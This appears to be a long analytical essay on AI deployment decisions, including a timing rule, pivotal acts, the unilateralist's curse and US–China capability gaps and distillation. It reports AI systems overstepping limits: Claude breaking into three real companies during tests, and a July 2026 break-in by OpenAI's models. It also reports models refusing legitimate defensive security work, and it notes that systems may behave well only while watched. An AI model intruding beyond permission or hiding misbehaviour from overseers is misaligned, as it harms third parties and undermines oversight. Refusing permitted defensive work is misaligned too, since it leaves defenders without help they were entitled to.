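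The problem is hard partly because nobody can easily tell which systems are dangerous. When developers penalise bad behaviour in training, they may teach a system to behave well only while people are watching. A reliable test for dangerous systems would make the problem much easier, since careful developers could prove the danger to everyone else and governments would know what to ban. Karnofsky expects trouble even if a safe system takes only, say, 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, because every developer able to build such a system would still have to make that effort.

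### A careful company and a monitoring agency

In a more detailed essay, Karnofsky follows a fictional company, Magma, which expects that within a year it will be able to build AI that would transform the world. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. He also imagines an agency called IAIA, after the International Atomic Energy Agency, that tracks powerful AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private charity to a treaty organisation. Its power comes mainly from its reputation, because it employs leading experts and governments usually follow its advice.

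Until Magma can trust its systems, it works to make them safe and protects them from theft. It also seeks deals with competitors, from limited information sharing to a full merger. A rival that owns shares in Magma has less reason to race against it, though such deals would have to comply with competition law. Meanwhile, the agency monitors other projects, encourages good safety practices and passes on useful research.

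Magma should deploy a system quickly once it has good reason to believe the system is powerful and safe. The system could find and patch security holes, speed up safety research, and help governments look for dangerous projects. Magma would also train it to refuse dangerous requests. Karnofsky hopes that people would adopt such systems widely because they seemed harmless, and that the resources gained from this would pay for research that kept careful developers ahead.

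If these measures fail, the agency might urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects around the world by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. Karnofsky can imagine Magma and the agency recommending using a system that might itself cause a catastrophe, because others were about to deploy something worse. He considers this a last resort, and warns that any developer will be biased toward thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

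Magma and the agency also have to decide what to tell other developers. Karnofsky's advice is roughly as follows.

| Information | Who should receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and warnings about common faults | Nearly everyone | Even a careless developer may fix a fault it knows about |
| Demonstrations of what the newest systems can do | Selected developers and officials | They can show the danger, but may also inspire others to race |
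| Research that helps with both safety and capability | Developers judged cautious, case by case | Publishing it could help an incautious developer catch up |
| Model weights | Nobody outside | A thief could deploy the system without much further work |

The first row assumes that the other developer is merely careless. A method that keeps a system under its developer's control would also give a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the bad principal problem. The last row requires security that leading companies may not have, as the reported break-in at OpenAI suggests.

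Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency both act well and trust each other, which he acknowledges is rosy. This assumption is useful for exploring what good actors could do, but it leaves out much of the difficulty. Several companies may each believe they are Magma, and he doesn't settle who should decide which developers count as cautious.

### Whether to wait another month

Karnofsky doesn't put numbers on how long Magma should keep testing. The following rule is our own illustration. Let p0 be the risk of disaster if the careful company deploys now, and p1 the risk if it deploys after another month's work. Let h be the chance that a reckless actor deploys during that month, and q the risk of disaster if it does. Waiting is better if

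hq + (1 − h)p1 < p0.

The left side is the total risk of waiting. Either the reckless actor deploys first, with risk q, or it doesn't and the careful company deploys a month later, with risk p1. Suppose a month's work would cut the company's own risk from 20% to 18%, and the reckless actor's system would carry a risk of 50%. If h is 5%, the total risk of waiting is 0.196, slightly below 0.20, so the company should wait. If h is 10%, the total is 0.212 and the company should deploy. The two choices are equally risky when

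h = (p0 − p1)/(q − p1),

which is 6.25% here.

Measuring the leads between developers would help to estimate h. If the company were confident that no reckless rival could match it for four months, h would be close to zero for most of that time, and the company could wait and decide again later. But if its estimate of the lead could be wrong by several months, it can't safely count on having that time.

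The answer may change from month to month. If a second month of testing would cut the risk only from 18% to 17%, the company should wait only if h is below about 3%. If h stays at 5%, the company would therefore test for one month and then deploy.

Looking only one month ahead can also be a mistake. Suppose h is 10%, and engineers need two months to remove a serious fault, which would cut the risk of deploying the company's system from 20% to 5%. Under the one-month rule, the company would deploy immediately and accept the 20% risk. If it waited both months, the total risk would be about 14%, including the chance that the reckless actor deployed first. Before deciding to hurry, a company should therefore ask how soon its researchers could make the system much safer, as well as what they could do by next month.

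A company is also likely to misjudge q. It knows its own precautions in detail but sees little of its rival's, so it may easily overestimate the rival's recklessness. Suppose h is 10% and the company believes q is 50% when it is really 30%. The total risk of waiting is then 0.192 and the company should wait, but its error about the rival can be enough to make it deploy prematurely.

The company also has more reason to deploy early when it has more rivals. If each rival has an independent 2.5% chance of deploying recklessly in a given month, h is about 5% with two rivals and almost 10% with four. With the original figures, the company would wait if it had two such rivals and deploy if it had four, even though each rival's chance of deploying is the same in both cases.

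Two companies could both apply the rule and drive each other into deploying. If each believes the other is reckless, the first may shorten its tests. The second notices, raises its estimate of h and shortens its own. AI Safety Fundamentals, an education project on AI risk, describes this as a feedback loop in which even a fully informed and worried developer may cut corners because it thinks its own deployment would be less dangerous than someone else's. Each company could make the other safer by proving that it had no plans to deploy, so an inspector they both trusted might lower h for both.

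Proof of restraint works only on developers that would rather slow down. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky strongly rejected the common view that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they all want to slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, some developers would keep going even if every rival stopped, and reassuring them would do little to reduce h. Karnofsky was working for Anthropic by then, so he was not a neutral judge of its competitors.

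### Whether deploying removes the threat

The rule sets the risk of deploying now at p0 and adds no risk from the reckless actor. This assumes that the reckless actor can do no harm once the careful company has deployed. That might be true if the careful company's system could stop the reckless actor from operating. But releasing a better chatbot gives the reckless actor no reason to stop, and may give it a reason to hurry.

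Suppose instead that careful deployment leaves the reckless actor as likely to deploy as before and its system as dangerous. With h at 10% and q at 50%, the reckless actor adds a 5% risk of disaster during the month whatever the careful company does. Assume that the two systems' risks are independent, and that the company will deploy at the end of the month in any case. The total risk is then

- 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.24 if the company deploys now
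- 1 − 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.221 if it waits.

The reckless actor adds the same risk whether the company deploys now or waits, because hurrying doesn't prevent anything that actor might do. Waiting is therefore better whenever another month would make the company's own system safer, even if the reckless actor is almost certain to deploy. With these numbers, deploying immediately would be better only if it removed nearly half of the reckless actor's 5% risk.

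Deploying first might help defend against some threats. If the reckless actor is about to release a system that can break into networks, a careful company could give its own system to banks and power companies so that they could repair their weaknesses first. Repairs take time, so an earlier start would help. The company could limit access to these defenders, because a public release would also give the system to attackers. Early deployment would do less against an engineered pathogen, because people would still have to test and manufacture a vaccine even if AI designed it overnight.

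Karnofsky adds that a dangerous AI system may find it harder to make money or gain allies in a world full of equally powerful safe ones. That would reduce q but not the chance that the reckless actor deploys. This effect depends on attack not being much easier than defence, since otherwise many safe systems might still fail to stop one dangerous system from doing something irreversible.

Deployment can also raise h. Competitors may learn from a public system's outputs, and a spectacular release shows them what is possible. A company that says it must deploy because of a reckless rival should therefore be able to explain how deployment would hold that rival back, and why a private release to defenders wouldn't do so more safely. If it can't, the rival may still threaten its profits or influence, but that isn't a safety reason to deploy quickly.

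### When several careful developers decide separately

Things can still go wrong if every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity*, consider a group whose members care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone, such as releasing a technology. If each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

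If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. The developer that releases it is also likely to be the one that has underestimated the risk most. For example, the true risk might be 30%, while the five developers estimate it at 15%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 45%, and each would accept any risk below 20%. Their average estimate is correct, but the developer with the lowest estimate still releases the system.

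Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from a similar effect in auctions, the winner's curse. The winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A developer that is alone in wanting to release a system should likewise ask what the others have noticed, though they may oppose the release only because it would hurt their sales.

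The curse also applies to judgements about rivals. A company may correctly believe that its system needs more work but wrongly conclude that a rival is about to deploy a worse one. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one deploys too early is again 41%, even though all five would rather have waited. One company's false alarm could lead the others to deploy too, because its release might convince them that the race had reached its last stage.

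Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages members of a group from acting alone. Developers could pool their evidence before deciding, defer to the prevailing opinion, or put a release to a vote. If three of the five had to agree to a release, and their errors were still independent, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41% to less than 1%. A vote would help much less if the developers all missed the same fault.

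Conformity can also stop a good action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that those who proposed the principle of conformity concede that history doesn't clearly support it. A lone dissenter is sometimes right, and a group can be slow to see it. Giving everyone a veto would reverse the problem. If a system were safe and each of the five had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocked it would be 41%.

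The best rule for deciding when to deploy depends on which mistake is easier to correct. Developers who wrongly hold back a useful system can usually release it later, but an open-weight release is permanent. The case for seeking agreement among developers before release is therefore strong for open-weight systems and weaker for hosted services, which can be withdrawn. A reckless developer would ignore the others' decision in either case, so agreement among careful developers reduces their own mistakes but does not stop a reckless one from deploying first.

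### The pivotal act

One proposal is to make the timing rule's unstated premise true by force. Arbital, an online reference work, introduced the term "pivotal act", with a deliberately restricted meaning, for an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Arbital's *Pivotal act* explains that researchers now use the term for good events that settle whether humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI, or greatly improve the odds. Preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising would qualify, but curing cancer would not, because other developers could still build a dangerous system the next day.

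In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the first careful developer will need to perform such an act. His argument has four steps:

1. Careful developers can't solve the problem by refusing to build AGI, because suitable chips are everywhere and methods keep improving. Two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, he expects five other actors to be able to do so.
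2. Building a weak and safe system doesn't help either, since it won't stop somebody else from building a strong and unsafe one six months later.
3. So while only a few actors have AGI, one of them must use it to do something large enough to prevent the others from causing a catastrophe.
4. No weak system could do this. If people could stop every other project with safe tools, they could do it today without waiting for AGI.

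Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required. Destroying the existing chips would delay developers only until factories made more, so a lasting solution would also have to prevent new ones from being made.

Yudkowsky himself considers the plan extremely dangerous because of its fourth step. A system able to destroy the world's AI chips could also kill a great many people, and its builders would have to make it safe before they had operated anything comparable. He thinks developers are not on course to manage this. His argument is therefore better read as a description of what survival would require than as a plan he expects to work.

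The argument is strongest in showing that some plans would leave the danger in place. But it assumes that many actors will soon be able to cause a catastrophe and that at least one of them will. It also assumes that governments won't stop them in time, even after seeing what AI can do. Someone who rejects this second assumption can accept that the world must prevent reckless deployment and still deny that an AI company should be the one to do it.

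### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch takes this second position in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), arguing that merely planning to shut down all other AI projects by force would do damage long before anyone could carry out the plan. A company with that aim would have to recruit people willing to sabotage other companies and violate their property. Those employees would distrust outsiders and, as the staff grew, one another. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before a rival could stop them.

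Other developers would also learn of the plan, for instance when employees changed jobs. These developers would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would try to finish first. In the race model, this is a rise in enmity, and it is rational because a company that loses expects the winner to attack it.

The post *Claim* reaches a similar conclusion using a game between two equally capable developers, though its author warns that he didn't check the results carefully. An example with our own numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose disaster is worth −1 and a world without powerful AI is worth 0. A developer values its own success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.3. Any attempt to build powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing disaster, and the rival has already started.

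If whoever succeeds first will stop the other, only one attempt reaches the dangerous stage. Joining the race gives the second developer an even chance of being first and is worth −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.12. Staying out is worth −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.04, so the developer joins. If neither can stop the other, joining means both attempts go ahead, and the chance that neither causes disaster falls to 64%. Joining is then worth −0.36 + 0.64 × 0.4, or about −0.10, so the developer stays out. A credible pivotal act encourages the second developer to race because it removes the extra danger of a second attempt. It may still leave the world safer than two completed attempts would, but in this example the second developer would not race if neither could stop the other.

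Critch's main objection to the argument itself is that a company with powerful AI doesn't have to do everything alone. Before it builds AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those people could then help bring in regulation. He accepts that humanity should develop ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, including devices that disable hardware without explosives, but he objects to AI companies planning to build and use them.

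One reader replied that most supporters of a pivotal act imagine a world where they have already failed to persuade governments. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if the United Nations won't do it. The disagreement is thus largely about how governments respond to evidence. Governments have become much more interested in AI since 2022, which supports Critch's position, but that interest can also lead them to build AI faster.

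A contributor to *pivotal acts means something specific* rejects the broader complaint that one heroic act rarely resolves a complicated situation. The contributor argues that this may usually be true, but that the rule doesn't help anyone recognise an exception, and AGI has no close precedent. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses pivotal acts without examining them, but it gives no evidence that AGI is an exception.

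A pivotal act would also face the same obstacle as a company leader's attempt to seize a state. Machines that could find and destroy chips would need factories, specialised parts and many contractors, so a government could discover the project and seize the AI before the machines worked.

### Who would be governing whom

A pivotal act by a private company would be a destabilising use of AI, because disabling another country's data centres weakens that country's infrastructure. If the company also had to stop anyone from rebuilding them, it would need to monitor chip factories and computers everywhere and punish those who disobeyed. That would be a governing use of AI, which the company would have no legal authority to carry out in most countries. Even if the company's motives were entirely good, the targeted government would see a foreign company attacking its industry and claiming a permanent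 right to inspect it.

The unilateralist's curse makes this more worrying. If several developers were ready to perform a pivotal act, the first to try might well be the one that most overestimated how safe its own system was, or how dangerous the others were. An executive who wanted power for its own sake could use the same argument, and outsiders might learn which motive the executive had only when the company gave up its control or kept it.

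In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposes that many institutions should bring about the change together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Companies might design the devices, and governments might install them in their own territory. He thinks this could happen in stages and would frighten people less than one laboratory's secret plan.

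In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected the proposal seemed less frightening than "burn all GPUs" only because it was vaguer. He has a point, since spreading the work among many institutions doesn't reduce the surveillance or force the system needs. It does give more people a chance to refuse, which is valuable if one of them tries to misuse the system. But a reckless state could refuse too, and the others would then have to accept a gap in the monitoring or coerce that state.

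Magma and its agency are closer to Critch's position, because they ask governments to act and resort to force only after other measures have failed. Karnofsky also says he aims to leave today's governments in charge of the same populations. But a government can use an emergency to entrench itself, so an agency that recommended force would need to limit how governments used it and for how long.

### The dangerous valley

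Guest and colleagues describe a case in which reducing a system's risk is not an improvement, contrary to what the timing rule assumes. If a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer won't deploy it, because the developer would suffer from the disaster too. If it is very safe, the developer deploys it and society mostly benefits. There is a dangerous valley between the two, where the system is safe enough for the developer to want to deploy it but too unsafe for everyone else.

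Suppose that a developer would gain 10 from deploying a system and lose 40 in a disaster. It deploys if the risk of disaster is below 10/40, or 25%. Society as a whole would gain 20 from the system but lose 1,000 in a disaster, so it should accept a risk of only 2%. In the valley between 2% and 25%, the developer deploys a system that society should reject. If safety researchers reduce the risk from 30% to 10%, the developer deploys a system it would otherwise have held back, and society faces a 10% chance of disaster.

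A developer can also enter the valley by accident, because it may overestimate how well its safety methods work. Guest and colleagues add that regulators and others who influence the decision can be tempted in the same way. A minister who expects AI to help against a foreign rival may accept a risk that the public would not. The valley can also appear before release, because a capable enough system may be dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it, as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models showed.

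Partial safety work is still worth doing if researchers continue until the system reaches the far side of the valley, or if somebody can prevent deployment until then. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block a system whose risk is too high for society. They also mention windfall clauses, which are promises to share profits. In the example above, a clause that cut the developer's gain from 10 to 4 would lower the risk it was willing to accept from 25% to 10%. Limiting access to large computing clusters and protecting model weights better would leave fewer developers able to deploy such a system, though limiting computing power could also concentrate power among those who still had access.

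The careful company in the timing example would be inside this valley. Its risk is 20% now and 18% after another month, far above the 2% that society should accept in the valley example. If nobody can stop the reckless actor, the company can use the rule to find the less dangerous choice, but a regulator that could stop both should allow neither to deploy.

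## How long a head start lasts and what it can buy

A careful developer or a regulator can prepare for a reckless deployment only until the reckless developer has an equivalent system. New abilities, including dangerous ones, usually appear first in the few laboratories that can afford the largest training runs. These abilities then get cheaper to develop as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods, so others can develop them too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-3 as an early example. Training it in 2020 took computing power worth an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost, and 29 organisations have since trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

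Researchers disagree about how fast the computing power needed to match an existing result falls. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that it may fall sixtyfold each year. One commenter called that an overestimate but thought that threefold was too low. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have to wait about 25 months to match the leader's result at the threefold rate, and less than seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

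### What the published gaps measure

Criminals and terrorists can download open-weight models, so the time those models lag behind closed ones is a rough guide to when such groups will get a new ability. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. It repeatedly recalculates an index of many tests from random samples of the scores, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A stricter test, which uses the open model's central estimate, gives a lag of six months.

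Competition between states depends more on the gap between countries. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Chinese models may therefore be less far behind in hacking than in general ability, although the two institutes used different tests and covered different periods.

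All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. As scaling01 points out, one can also estimate how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The second figure matters more to someone preparing a defence, but it is a forecast. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. If Chinese models gained two points a month, they would need nine months to reach 65, regardless of when American models first passed 47.

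Published estimates of the gap also leave out unreleased models. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has likewise warned that the gap may be widening unseen, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

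A gap measured in months doesn't show how many copies of a model each side can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to factory equipment, since a firm with few production lines can still make an excellent product but can't make it in large numbers. If two countries had equally good models and one had 16 times the computing power, it could run about 16 times as many copies. That would matter a great deal for staffing ministries or attacking many networks at once, but much less for a single act that needs one very capable system.

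### How Chinese laboratories draft behind American ones

A gap of seven months is small given how few chips Chinese laboratories have. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, IFP expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 months of that through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch AI observes.

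A sixteenfold increase in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Distillation is then worth two doublings, which matches 80,000 Hours' comparison of it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. Drafting is any progress a follower gains from the leader's work. Besides distilling, a follower can copy training methods the leader has proven. It can buy the same datasets and training environments a few months later for much less money. It can also read published research, pick up ideas at parties in San Francisco, or steal methods and model weights.

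American chips help Chinese laboratories in a different way, because the chips keep working even if American research slows down. The laboratories gain access to them mainly by renting. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, to use about 300 servers they had rented there.

Distillation lets a follower skip much of the trial and error. American companies now use more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can train directly on the successful solutions. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics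 test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This is good evidence that distillation works on small models, but it can't show how much distillation adds to a model near the frontier.

Chinese companies seem to value the output of American models. Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages that five Chinese firms had collected from its models in five months. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). One of the six, Moonshot AI, says the performance of its Kimi K3 model comes from its own design changes.

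Several writers doubt that distillation matters as much as IFP believes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. It says Chinese experts could write equally good starting data, though more slowly and at greater cost. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that distillation helps most where a laboratory lacks a training process of its own. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese laboratories have published innovations of their own.

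ChinaTalk suspects, on the contrary, that drafting as a whole narrows the gap by more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one of its channels. But its figures aren't fully consistent. If the true gap is nine months once unreleased models are counted, and drafting narrows it by at least 6.5, then China would be at least 15.5 months behind without drafting. That is more than the 13 months predicted from computing power and the 13 to 14 in ChinaTalk's summary. Either one of the estimates is too high or something else, such as talent, adds to the American lead.

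### Whether American laboratories can stop distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in less than 1% of attempts, down from 54%. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation, and Hindustan Times reports that the company might lose 5–7% of its revenue because of its new measures. Both companies are judging their own defences, but Anthropic would be unlikely to risk such a loss for measures it thought useless.

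Some Chinese releases have already been delayed. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Zhipu AI missed its November date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and an unnamed source partly blames better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing power. On 19 November a US rule began requiring licences to rent large amounts of overseas computing power to Chinese companies. The rule and the safeguards came so close together that their effects on the delays can't be separated.

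Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Chinese resellers known as transfer stations provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training on these reconstructions greatly improved other models.

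Hiding the reasoning helps least with coding, because the customer can see each action a model takes when it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer. A Chinese laboratory can train on those actions, test the resulting code and continue with its own reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk describes this kind of coding as perhaps the biggest safety concern, because a model that programs well can help build its successor or break into other people's systems.

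Helen Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that distillation is only one of several sources of leaks, alongside hacking and disloyal employees. She warned that some countermeasures could make American companies less competitive or draw resources away from other threats, so she favoured measures that work against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse.

Cutting Chinese laboratories off could also make them more independent. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other developers' models, although he acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leader. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* thinks the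 chip rules may speed up China's move to domestic chips. The current measures might therefore lengthen the American lead for a year or two but leave the United States with a rival that no longer needs its models.

### What a slowdown would do to the lead

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese progress might slow too, to the extent that it depends on the United States. Many people assume instead that Chinese laboratories would carry on at the same speed and overtake the American ones. To judge whether they would, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, one has to know how much Chinese capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States, which can't be worked out from today's gap.

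Suppose Chinese laboratories are nine months behind, and American laboratories halve their speed for a year. The Americans then make six months' worth of progress at the old rate. If the Chinese make a full 12 months' worth, the gap falls to three months. But if half of Chinese progress depends on American advances and slows with them, the Chinese make only nine months' worth and the gap falls to six months.

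The first of two policies ChinaTalk examines would restrict what American laboratories can use, for example by limiting their computing power. According to ChinaTalk, the laboratories would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. We can use IFP's figures to estimate where the lead would eventually settle, but the estimate depends on whether distillation cuts the lead from computing power by half or by a fixed 6.5 months.

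| American computing power | Ratio to Chinese | Lead from computing power | Lead if distillation wins back half | Lead if it wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Cut by three quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

A moderate cut leaves some lead under either assumption, but a deep cut might eliminate it. If export controls halved Chinese computing power while American laboratories gave up half of theirs, the ratio would stay at 16 to 1.

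The second policy lets laboratories keep building but makes them test new models for longer before release. This doesn't slow American research, but it leaves Chinese laboratories with older models to learn from. Suppose we rate each model by the month in which American laboratories reached its level internally. The American laboratories are now at month 20, their best public model is at month 18 and the best Chinese model is at month 11. If the American laboratories held their models back for another six months, their best public model would be at month 12.

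| Progress that Chinese laboratories lose | Best Chinese model | Gap to best public American model | Gap to best internal American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 11 | 1 month | 9 months |
| Three months | Month 8 | 4 months | 12 months |
| Six months | Month 5 | 7 months | 15 months |

In every row the true gap is at least as large as before, which supports ChinaTalk's view that delays would preserve the lead and might widen it. But the public could end up with American models barely better than Chinese ones. Stopping distillation and delaying releases deprive Chinese laboratories of much the same benefit, so doing both would have less effect than the sum of the two. If distillation has already fallen by 90% or more, a delay would take less away from these laboratories, though it would still keep them from seeing what is possible.

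The strongest objection is that IFP converted computing power into months using past progress, when people did most of the research, and automated research may progress at a different rate. If American laboratories agreed not to automate AI research while Chinese ones automated theirs, the Chinese could start improving their models quickly without copying anyone else's. However, Hindustan Times reports that some researchers at Chinese laboratories think self-improving AI may need sophisticated infrastructure that laboratories relying on distillation won't have.

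A complete stop by American laboratories would also differ from a slowdown, because Chinese laboratories could overtake them. Copying can only bring a follower level with the leader, but Chinese laboratories have their own chips and researchers and could continue from there. If they moved at half their normal speed without new American models to copy, they would need 18 months to close a nine-month gap. On those assumptions, American laboratories would still be slightly ahead after a one-year stop but behind after a two-year stop.

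### What defenders can do with the time

Companies have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting who can use their most dangerous models. Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 but did not release it to the general public. 80,000 Hours calls Mythos the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. On 9 June that year, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with public access. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) describes Fable 5 as briefly the most capable system in the world. Ordinary customers therefore waited less than six months for a model at least as strong as Mythos, though one with safeguards against misuse. 80,000 Hours expects China to match the best American models about six months after they appear.

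OpenAI similarly gave different users different levels of access to one model. In September 2026 Axios reported that the company would limit the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, while the version for ordinary customers refused advanced hacking requests. By December approved security customers could also use GPT-6 Cyber, the model that found the flaws in Firefox.

Finding a flaw gives defenders an advantage only if they repair it in time. Suppose testers find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and programmers repair 150 a month. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, 400 flaws remain, but after seven months programmers would have repaired them all. Hospitals and power companies must then install the repairs, and attackers can study each repair to learn what flaw it fixes in the older version. So an early list of flaws does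 the most good if the same programme also pays for programmers and helps slow organisations to update.

Defenders could also use the time to improve detection. Cain reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own tests and found that Claude had broken into three real companies, two of which did not know until Anthropic told them. A deliberate attacker would not have told them, and organisations that miss such intrusions are poorly prepared for sabotage.

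Medicines take longer to develop than software. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, so a seven-month lead would have ended before the vaccine was authorised. Defenders also don't know in advance which pathogen an attacker would choose. They could do more in a few months by stockpiling masks, improving ventilation and checking orders for synthetic DNA, because these measures help against many pathogens.

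Governments can make some rules quickly. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) traces the June order against foreign use of Fable 5 to a private letter from the US Commerce Department. The order came within days of the model's release, and the suspension lasted until 1 July. An emergency order can take effect well before a lead runs out, but this one also shut out allies. In August, according to Cain, the White House presented laboratories with a voluntary framework that would give the government 30 days to test models' hacking skills before release. That is enough time to discover a danger, but probably not to repair much.

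### Restricting access or preparing for the spread

Bernardi and colleagues argue that restrictions will work less well as more developers become able to build dangerous systems. Some developers will leave out safeguards, and people with access to a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. Models also leak, as Meta's Llama did within a week of its release to researchers. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to adapt by reducing the harm an AI ability does once it has spread.

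They distinguish three kinds of measures. Applied to an AI attack on a power grid, they would work as follows:

- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt, for example through international agreements to prosecute attackers.
- Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, for example through AI that finds intruders and networks that share warnings.
- Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, for example through spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

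Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face's security team investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's systems, leading American models refused to help because the team's requests looked like hacking. Cain reports that the team instead used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Bernardi and colleagues describe the same problem in biology, where keeping information about viruses out of a model may hinder a student or a vaccine researcher as well as a terrorist. Giving trusted defenders special access can solve part of this problem if they have it before the emergency.

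Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, doubts that a handful of American companies can contain knowledge for long when millions of people have reasons to learn from it. This is a strong argument against any plan that relies on permanent secrecy, but a restriction that fails after seven months may still have given a bank time to repair its network. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* points out that distillers can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures, so the copy may be more dangerous than the original.

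Adaptation has limits. A city can restore its electricity after an attack, but nobody can undo a pandemic that has killed millions, so the case for restricting access is stronger for engineered pathogens than for most hacking. Adaptation also takes time, and Bernardi and colleagues present it as a complement to restrictions. The two conflict mainly when a government treats a restriction as a solution and puts off adapting.

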